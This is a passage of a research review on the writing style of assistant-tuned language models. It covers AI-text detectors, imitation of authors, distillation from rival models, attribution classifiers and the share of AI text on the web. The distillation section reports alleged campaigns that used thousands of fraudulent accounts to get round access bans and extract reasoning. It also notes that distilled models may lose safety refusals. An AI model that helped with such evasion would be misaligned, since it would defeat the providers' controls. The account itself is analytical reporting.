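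Xu and colleagues leave open whether current methods can reliably identify text from true base models. Pangram and GPTZero both gave free access or credits to that study and the one by Anand and colleagues, but neither company appears to have replied publicly to the findings. Pangram describes text in its "fully AI-generated" category as "typically straight from an AI model like ChatGPT". It says version 3.1 performs better on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, all of which are assistants. Since assistants write most of the machine text that teachers and publishers receive, a detector company has little commercial reason to train on anything else.

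## Can an assistant-tuned model drop the style when asked?

Most of the assistant text in these detector tests came from ordinary requests that did not specify a style. If the assistant style is only a default, a clear instruction should remove it. Instructions do change some of its features. A longer system prompt changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's grammar, and all twelve models that Freeburg tested dropped nearly all their Markdown when asked, though GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes. Imitating samples of one person's writing is a harder test because the model has to change its whole style rather than a single habit.

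### Writing in the style of a given author

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ran this test in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose 99 well-known writers with a large body of work from before 2022: 33 bloggers, 33 fiction writers and 33 scientists. Each model was given five passages by a writer and wrote a new piece in that style on a topic it chose. It also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain request, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Because the topics match, any difference in detection between the two pieces should come from the prompt.

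This produced 297 pieces of each kind, which Epoch compared with 495 real passages by the same writers. All were about 500 words long. The table shows how often three commercial detectors were wrong.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain requests missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
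| Fiction imitations missed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Blog imitations missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The 90% intervals for the three overall miss rates on imitations span roughly 8% to 22%. The detectors missed almost nothing from plain requests, so the samples and the instruction did change the style. But they still identified at least four out of five imitations as machine-written. Epoch counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, the miss rate falls to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

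All three detectors had the most trouble with scientific text, but they caught almost all the fiction. Scientific prose is already close to the assistant style, so a model has less to change. Assistant-style fiction is further from what a novelist would write, and five samples were rarely enough to close that gap. The detectors still caught nearly every scientific piece written from a plain request, so the models' default style is recognisable in science too.

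Gemini accounts for much of the scientific result. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, compared with 4 of Claude's and 5 of GPT-5.5's. These groups are small, but the difference is large enough to justify examining what Gemini did differently.

### Sounding like one particular person

Detectors don't measure whether a text resembles the writer it imitates. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured this resemblance for 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied little between reviews. For each reviewer, six models each read three reviews and wrote an imitation about a different kind of product. A separate program, trained to place texts by the same author close together, then measured the distance between each imitation and the real reviews.

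Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.38. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, all averaged above 0.43, so their imitations were typically further from the target than a review by a different person. With a cut-off of 0.265, 32.5% of Gemini's imitations could pass as the reviewer's own work, compared with between 0% and 2.5% for each of the other models. Detailed style guidance made little difference, except that it made Grok 4.1 Fast's imitations worse.

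Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the less detailed prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". The more detailed prompt forbade copying, but the reviews still contained 690. Two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches. Epoch tested a later Gemini model. If that model also reused sentences from its five samples, some of the passages the detectors missed may have been partly human text.

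Most of the other models repeated fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. People have favorite expressions that they use no matter what product they are reviewing, and these models tended not to reproduce them.

The models also kept styles of their own while imitating the same 100 people. A classifier that counted words and word pairs could identify the writer of a review, either a human or one of the six models, with about 87% accuracy. Typography may explain some of that accuracy. The classifier's most useful words include "I've", "it's", "don't" and "you're" twice each, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. A model that always types curly apostrophes is easy to recognise, however well it imitates a person's prose.

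Less consistent writers are harder to copy. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six slightly older models five samples by each of 400 ordinary authors, along with a summary of what to write. A trained classifier then judged whether the model's text and the author's real text on that subject came from the same person.

| Genre | Judged same author, no samples | Judged same author, five samples |
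|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The news figures are weak evidence about style, because they were almost as high without samples of the journalist's writing. The classifier was probably responding to subject matter. On blogs, where personal style varies more, the samples roughly doubled the success rate, but about 80% of the imitations still failed. Going from two samples to ten hardly changed the results. Wang and colleagues also ran GPTZero on the output of four of the models. It classified most of the text as AI-written in every case except email by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% of which passed as human.

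### Editing someone else's text

Editing should be easier, because the text already has a human style and the model can preserve it by leaving most of the words alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student revised it. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku later revised the same drafts using the same comments. Some of their instructions were for a general revision, and others were for minimal edits that made only necessary corrections.

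| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | typically under 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |
| Pronouns | typically under 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |

Asking for minimal edits reduced the changes only slightly. The experts' comments may partly explain this, because they covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so addressing them all would have taken more than correcting errors. But the students had the same comments and barely changed their mix of parts of speech. The models' changes also moved the essays towards the impersonal, adjective-heavy prose that tuned models write by default.

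Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons", and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps", but still concluded that America was not ready.

If a model changes every text in the same direction, the writers it edits should sound more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text's writing complexity and compared how much the scores varied before and after polishing. The paper's headline figure is a 21% to 50% reduction in variance.

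Variance fell significantly, by between 18% and 50%, in ten of the 12 combinations of model, collection and prompt in the main results. When Gemini rephrased the Reddit stories, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts, variance rose by 23%. The prompts were neutral and didn't ask the models to keep the author's voice, so these results show the models' default behavior, not how far instructions can change it.

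Polishing also removed some clues to the author's personal traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to infer these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the polished versions. For political affiliation, their F1 score, a common accuracy measure, fell from 0.66 to 0.59, while random guessing would score 0.49. The classifiers thus kept more than half of their advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may also have occurred because they were not trained on polished text.

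### Prompting compared with further training

These experiments changed only the model's input, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on literary prose. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample excerpts as the writers. For 30 living authors, the study also used versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on one author's complete works.

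The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. An odds ratio above 1 means they favoured the AI excerpt. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to author's style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) |
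| General readers, closeness to author's style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |

These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. The ratio of 8.16 means that trained writers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not eight times as often as the human one. The odds were about 2.8 to 1 for the AI text and 1 to 2.8 for the human text, and dividing the first by the second gives about 8. Likewise, the 0.16 for prompted models means that trained writers chose the AI excerpt about 29% of the time. On quality, their share of AI choices rose from about 27% with prompting to 58% with fine-tuning.

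*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the AI text in 62% when it was fine-tuned. The study has the same design as the earlier one and its experts are again 28 writers from such programmes, so it is not an independent replication. Its higher percentages probably come from counting each pair once, by the majority vote of its judges.

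The detectors' results changed even more than the readers' preferences. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, close to its usual rate for ordinary assistant text, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any human excerpt. There was only one fine-tuned excerpt per author, so Pangram's 3% is a single text out of 30, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. Even so, the gap is far too wide to be chance. Copying doesn't explain it either, because Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the fine-tuned excerpts for phrases taken verbatim from the authors' books and found none.

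The readers' choices suggest that the trained writers were reacting to the same style that the detectors pick up. Among prompted excerpts, trained writers were less likely to choose those with higher Pangram scores, and this effect was much weaker for general readers. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the effect on trained writers. Among excerpts from fine-tuned models, clichés had no measurable effect of this kind.

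Instructions and samples therefore partly change the style, and further training can change it much more. The size of the difference is uncertain because the prompted and fine-tuned conditions also differed in other ways. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. A fine-tuned model was also trained on an author's complete works, whereas a prompted one was given 20 excerpts. But the result agrees with that of Xu and colleagues, who trained models further on web pages rather than on one author's work.

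Base models seem to adopt a new style from examples more easily than tuned models do. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a page of examples was enough to make a base model answer much like an assistant. The tuned models here were given several pages of human prose and mostly kept their usual style. This may be because tuning usually concentrates probability on fewer words, so a human author's less predictable choices remain unlikely even when the samples are full of them. Testing this would require giving base models the same samples, which none of these imitation experiments did. The closest evidence comes from Milička and colleagues, who found that a base Llama model stayed close to the author's style when given only 500 words.

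## Have open models taken on ChatGPT's style?

In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, training GPT-4o on an author's books changed its style far more than giving it instructions and samples did. Developers can use the same method to give one model another's style. In 2023, several groups trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, on ChatGPT's answers. Later open models also share many of ChatGPT's habits, but copying is only one possible reason, and a classifier can usually distinguish one company's model from another's.

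### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves its answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs then teaches a base model to answer in the same way. A developer who owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible token. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text, so outsiders have to train on the sampled tokens alone.

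*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, showed how cheap this could be. The researchers used 175 instructions and answers written by people as examples, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, itself a tuned model, write 52,000 more pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on these pairs took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were. The researchers barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models.

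Two and a half weeks later, LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released *Vicuna* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted on a website called ShareGPT, so they didn't need to prompt ChatGPT themselves. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Vicuna's answers were more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. Both were built on LLaMA base models, so much of the difference in style probably came from the models whose answers they were trained on.

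GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna a total score of 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and programming. Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning, but a judge that favoured the assistant style could still have given it a high score.

### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on ChatGPT's output had learned more than its style. They gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on different amounts of this data. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was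 which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

The table shows how quickly the style transferred. The last column gives a rough upper limit by comparing two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
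| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The first 20 million tokens of imitation training closed more than half the gap on every measure. But the same training did not improve accuracy on any of the benchmarks, which covered factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

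In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT and the student model both begin with an overview, list several differences and close with a paragraph starting "Overall". ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the student's is completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the student's errors.

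Gudibande and colleagues attribute the result to the small amount of training data, perhaps a thousandth of what a base model sees in pretraining. That is too little to teach LLaMA the facts that ChatGPT had learned and it hadn't. Style takes much less data to learn because almost every answer demonstrates it, whereas a particular fact may never come up. Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can already write assistant prose when given a page of examples, so fine-tuning only has to make that style the default.

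Narrower training worked much better. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, its score on Natural Questions rose to 27. Some of that gain may also come from style. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, which favors a model that has learned to reply in a few words over one that has learned to chat. However, this scoring rule can't explain the lack of progress on the other benchmarks, and larger base models improved on all of them.

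### The distillation of reasoning

Later distillation seems to have passed on skills as well as style. It targets particular abilities, as the factual questions did, and the training data often includes the teacher model's reasoning. From a worked solution, a student model can learn a method that applies to new problems, which a bare answer doesn't show. Base models have also improved greatly since LLaMA, so student models now start with more knowledge.

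Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies ran distillation campaigns against Claude, with over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. By comparison, Gudibande and colleagues had fewer than 100,000 training examples. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and to grade answers against a set of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says the other two companies mainly sought Claude's abilities in coding and using software tools.

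OpenAI described a similar change in a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved from extracting reasoning to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training. According to TechInformed, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

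These are accusations by competitors, and none includes a measurement of how much any student model's abilities improved. They are also weak evidence about prose style, because a student trained on millions of programming sessions could become much better at writing software without picking up Claude's way of writing an essay.

The choice of training data may also determine whether a student model learns the teacher's refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic with more imitation data, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep such safeguards. Both could be right, since general conversations contain refusals while coding answers contain hardly any.

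### Accusations and replies

OpenAI first raised the issue publicly in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American research. Later that month, Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims. Liu also asked the three companies named by Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from them.

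The dispute reached governments in September, when the US National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then attributed such campaigns to seven laboratories, but that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

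On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI had linked activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people connected with Moonshot, which has previously denied developing its models through distillation. The same article reports a newer claim, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models heavily on output from GPT-6 Astra. No published records confirm this claim.

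Anthropic and its competitors agree that distillation is legitimate, and American companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. But Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its models without permission, breaking its terms of service and using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around a ban on access from China. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

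Anthropic bases its case on internet addresses, payment methods, details attached to each request, and timing that matched MiniMax's product plans, rather than on how the Chinese models write. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. These records would be much stronger evidence than similar word choices, but Anthropic's post describes them without reproducing them. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for controls on chip exports, which it has long supported. Outsiders therefore have to take its account largely on trust, unless they can find traces of Anthropic's models in the Chinese models' text.

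### Naming the model behind a text

Different assistants write differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 the same 11,000 prompts. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

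The researchers repeated the test with the tuned versions of four open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and with their base versions. To find out which features of the text distinguished the models, they also altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four tuned open models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
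| Words only, in order | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words only, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Markdown marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The classifier still identified the right chat model almost nine times out of ten when the words were shuffled to remove all grammar, so word choice alone accounts for most of its accuracy. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to use phrases like "according to the text" and used "the", "and" and "of" less than the other models did. The classifier identified the chat model about half the time from the first token of an answer alone.

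The high scores for paraphrased text suggest that models differ in content as well as wording. But paraphrasing usually keeps the order of points and much of the detail, and accuracy fell by more than a third when summaries removed these. The decoding method made little difference. Given text from one Llama model, the classifier identified which of two sampling methods had produced it at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

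Tuned models were easier to tell apart than base models, which suggests that tuning has not given every model the same style. For Llama and Qwen, accuracy rose from 81.7% for the base versions to 97.8% for the tuned ones. Different prompts may explain part of the increase, because the base models continued web pages while the tuned models answered questions. A base model takes its style from the page it is continuing, which hides any habits of its own, whereas a tuned model has a default style that differs slightly from company to company.

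These profiles are specific to particular model versions. Freeburg's counts of em dashes differed more than sevenfold between two OpenAI models, so a classifier trained on the company's 2024 answers may not recognise text from its current models.

### Whether resemblance proves copying

Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues show directly that the answers a model is trained on can determine its style. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two apart only 59.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives 96.5% as the figure before this training, while its main results list 98.3% for the base versions and 99.9% for the companies' own tuned versions. The drop is large by any of these figures. The researchers also trained two copies of one Qwen base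 model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

So distillation can produce a close resemblance. But to infer distillation from a resemblance, we would need to know how often models resemble each other without it. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on this from another test, which used the five chat models and Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. They left one model out, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it assign the missing model's answers to whichever of the five seemed closest.

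The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that xAI, Grok's developer, copied OpenAI. The classifier also tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT, so the same reasoning would implicate Anthropic and Google. It had to assign each answer to one of the five, and ChatGPT may have had the most typical style.

DeepSeek V3's result is even harder to read as a sign of copying from ChatGPT. The classifier assigned 76.0% of DeepSeek V3's answers to Phi-4, although ChatGPT was among the options. Phi-4 and DeepSeek V3 both appeared in December 2024, so neither is likely to have learned from the other. They may have been trained on similar synthetic data, perhaps generated by the same model, but the test cannot show whether that happened or which model it was. In the pairwise tests, the classifier confused ChatGPT with DeepSeek more often than with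 any other model, but it still told the two apart 97.2% of the time. These results all concern an older model than those in the 2026 accusations.

A model that says it is ChatGPT wasn't necessarily trained on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna was, and LMSYS warned that it might not identify itself accurately. But a model can also pick up the name in pretraining, because the web is full of transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Unless its developer trains it to give another name, "ChatGPT" may be the most likely continuation of "I am". A correct self-description doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can copy millions of answers and delete every mention of the teacher model's name.

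A mark that is very unlikely to arise independently would be better evidence. Taori and colleagues put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text from Alpaca's public demo so that others might recognise it. Such a pattern might not survive in a student trained on the text, and in 2023 Gudibande and colleagues judged that the existing defences against imitation often had drawbacks that made them impractical. Researchers could also compare versions of a student from before and after a suspected campaign. A shift towards habits found only in the alleged teacher would be much stronger evidence than a shift towards habits that most assistants share.

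### Rival explanations for the resemblance

Training on copied answers is the cause with the best experimental support, because when Sun and colleagues changed the training answers, the style changed to match. Alpaca's and Vicuna's developers documented their copying. The experiments show that copying could also have shaped the style of large companies' tuned models, but nobody outside those companies knows how much copying took place.

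Milička and colleagues attribute the shared tendencies to similar pretraining data, largely from the web archive Common Crawl, and to the architecture that nearly all models use. Those two factors can make base models alike, but they don't explain why tuned models depart from their base versions in the same direction, since a tuned model has the same pretraining data and architecture as its base version. A base model could also learn the assistant style from chatbot text on the web, without anyone intending it.

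Companies may also hire similar raters or reuse the same public preference data. The evidence for a common human taste is weak, because Juzek and Ward's participants showed at most a slight preference for AI-favoured words. There is better evidence that reward models have similar preferences. Most of those that Peng and colleagues tested favoured "not X, but Y", though this finding covers only one construction, in Mandarin.

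These causes can be difficult to separate even in principle. If DeepSeek did use Claude to grade answers, its model could have absorbed Claude's preferences without imitating any of Claude's sentences. An accuser would call this distillation, though it could also be described as sharing a reward model. Some resemblance would also arise without any contact, because all assistants do the same job. A short overview followed by a list is a sensible way to answer a stranger's question, which might explain the similar layout but not the overuse of "tapestry".

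### One direction, many variants

Assistant models can share a common style even though classifiers can tell their text apart with high accuracy. Suppose that model A averages 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean on each of 20 independent features, and model B averages 2.4 above it. Both differ from people in the same direction on every feature, and they are much closer to each other than to people. A classifier using a single feature, where the gap between the models is 0.8 standard deviations, would name the right model only about 66% of the time. With all 20 features, the gap grows to 0.8 × √20, or about 3.6 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to about 96%.

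Milička and colleagues found that most models shifted texts in similar directions. They also cite a consensus that no single AI language exists, and coined the word "aidiolect" for an individual model's style. Gude and colleagues found that in news paragraphs, the tuned models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all favoured nouns with modifiers, participial clauses and coordinated nouns. The similarities therefore lie mainly in grammar and in a preference for general statements over names and dates. Openings, favourite words, dashes and Markdown vary much more between companies and versions.

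The size of the shared part is uncertain because Sun and colleagues did not include human writers. Answers to the same prompt had a word-overlap score of 0.50 when they came from different models and 0.66 when they came from the same model. Without a score for answers by two different people, we cannot tell whether 0.50 is high. Adding human and base-model answers to the test that leaves one model out would give a more direct measure. If the classifier nearly always attributed an unfamiliar assistant's text to another assistant, rather than to a person or a base model, that would be strong evidence that assistants from different companies share one style.

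## Do newer base models already write like assistants?

A model can learn from a rival's answers even if its developer never deliberately copies them. People have been publishing chatbot text on the web since November 2022, and most pretraining data comes from the web. A base model from 2026 has therefore probably trained on far more assistant prose than one from 2021, even if nobody has tuned it. Milička and colleagues compare OpenAI's older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it lacks the radioactive traces that atomic tests left in later steel. They could not rule out that newer base models, such as Llama, had trained on other models' output.

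### Assistant text in pretraining data

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) looked for chatbot text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two pretraining collections drawn from Common Crawl. They ran a detector on documents from each year and counted four telltale expressions: "delve", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Both measures were flat until ChatGPT's release, then rose sharply. Chatbots use "as a large language model" to describe themselves, so some of these documents probably contain unedited assistant replies.

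Chatbots don't explain every change in the data. Documents also became longer and easier to compress, but these trends began well before 2022.

Thomas and colleagues left out the part of Nemotron-CC its developers had generated with models, so the rise they found comes from ordinary web pages. Other developers also deliberately add synthetic text. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), readers point out that Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 describes pretraining data written by earlier Qwen models, along with "high-quality multi-task instruction data". A model trained on such data is still a base model, but it has learned to predict some text that shows an assistant doing tasks.

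### Estimates of the AI share

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate for the whole web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that, in August 2026, AI had written or edited about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text.

Their method corrects for the detectors' mistakes. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones. If the true AI share is θ, the detector will flag a share *q* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f* of all pages, which gives

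θ = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For example, if the detector flags 25% of pages, with *s* = 72% and *f* = 4.5%, the true share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues estimated *f* from snapshots taken before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been an error. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The figures for mixed-language pages therefore depend heavily on the correction. The full model estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page and adds Binoculars as a second detector for English.

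Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and open detector but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. The 10% figure is lower partly because Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI pages that the detector missed. They also seem to have used a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of pages in 2021. By the formula above, the two results would agree if the stricter threshold caught only about 30% of AI pages, but neither study measured this.

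Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center flagged over a third of the pages in their sample that were published after ChatGPT's release. This figure comes from a small part of the sample because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's description of the method.

Estimates for particular kinds of text vary even more. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports results from the marketing firm Graphite, which sampled 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers open-access medical articles, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates for several popular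 websites.

| Kind of text | AI share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| .com pages, August 2026 | 29.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| .gov pages, August 2026 | 5.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| New English web articles, since early 2025 | about 50% | Graphite |
| American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| Open-access medical articles, March 2025 | 11.2% | *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* |
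| Medium and Quora contributions | about 40% | *Machines in the Crowd?* |
| New English Wikipedia articles | over 5% | *Machines in the Crowd?* |
| Reddit posts, 2022 to mid-2024 | about 2.5% | *Machines in the Crowd?* |

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% in smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged opinion pieces at 6.4 times the rate of news articles. The overall figure of 9.1% includes 3.9% that Pangram labeled as a mixture of human and AI writing. Pangram employees co-wrote the study, but GPTZero's classifications matched Pangram's on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

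The medical figure is probably too low. The detector flagged only 40% of papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues' word counts, which can pick up light editing, also gave a much higher figure for biomedical abstracts.

### What these estimates measure

All the estimates in the table rely on detectors, which respond mainly to the assistant style. The open Pangram model, for example, was trained on text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a tuned Llama 3.3. This bias matters little for judging contamination, because a new base model will learn the assistant style from text that has it, whoever wrote it.

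The style of the contamination also changes over time. Bestvater and colleagues counted some features typical of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. A group of favoured words, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still at 26 in early 2026. Em dashes did not start rising until 2025, then reached 11 per 10,000 words in early 2026, about twice their rate three years earlier. A base model trained on recent pages may pick up different habits from one trained on pages from 2023.

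The AI share of a training set also differs from that of a snapshot, because developers combine snapshots from many years and filter them. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that the AI share of the web was about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. Base models released in 2024, such as Llama 3.1, probably learned from web data that was at most a few percent AI text. Most published tests of base models' style involve models of about that age, so they provide little evidence of how a 24% share would affect style.

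### Refusals by base models

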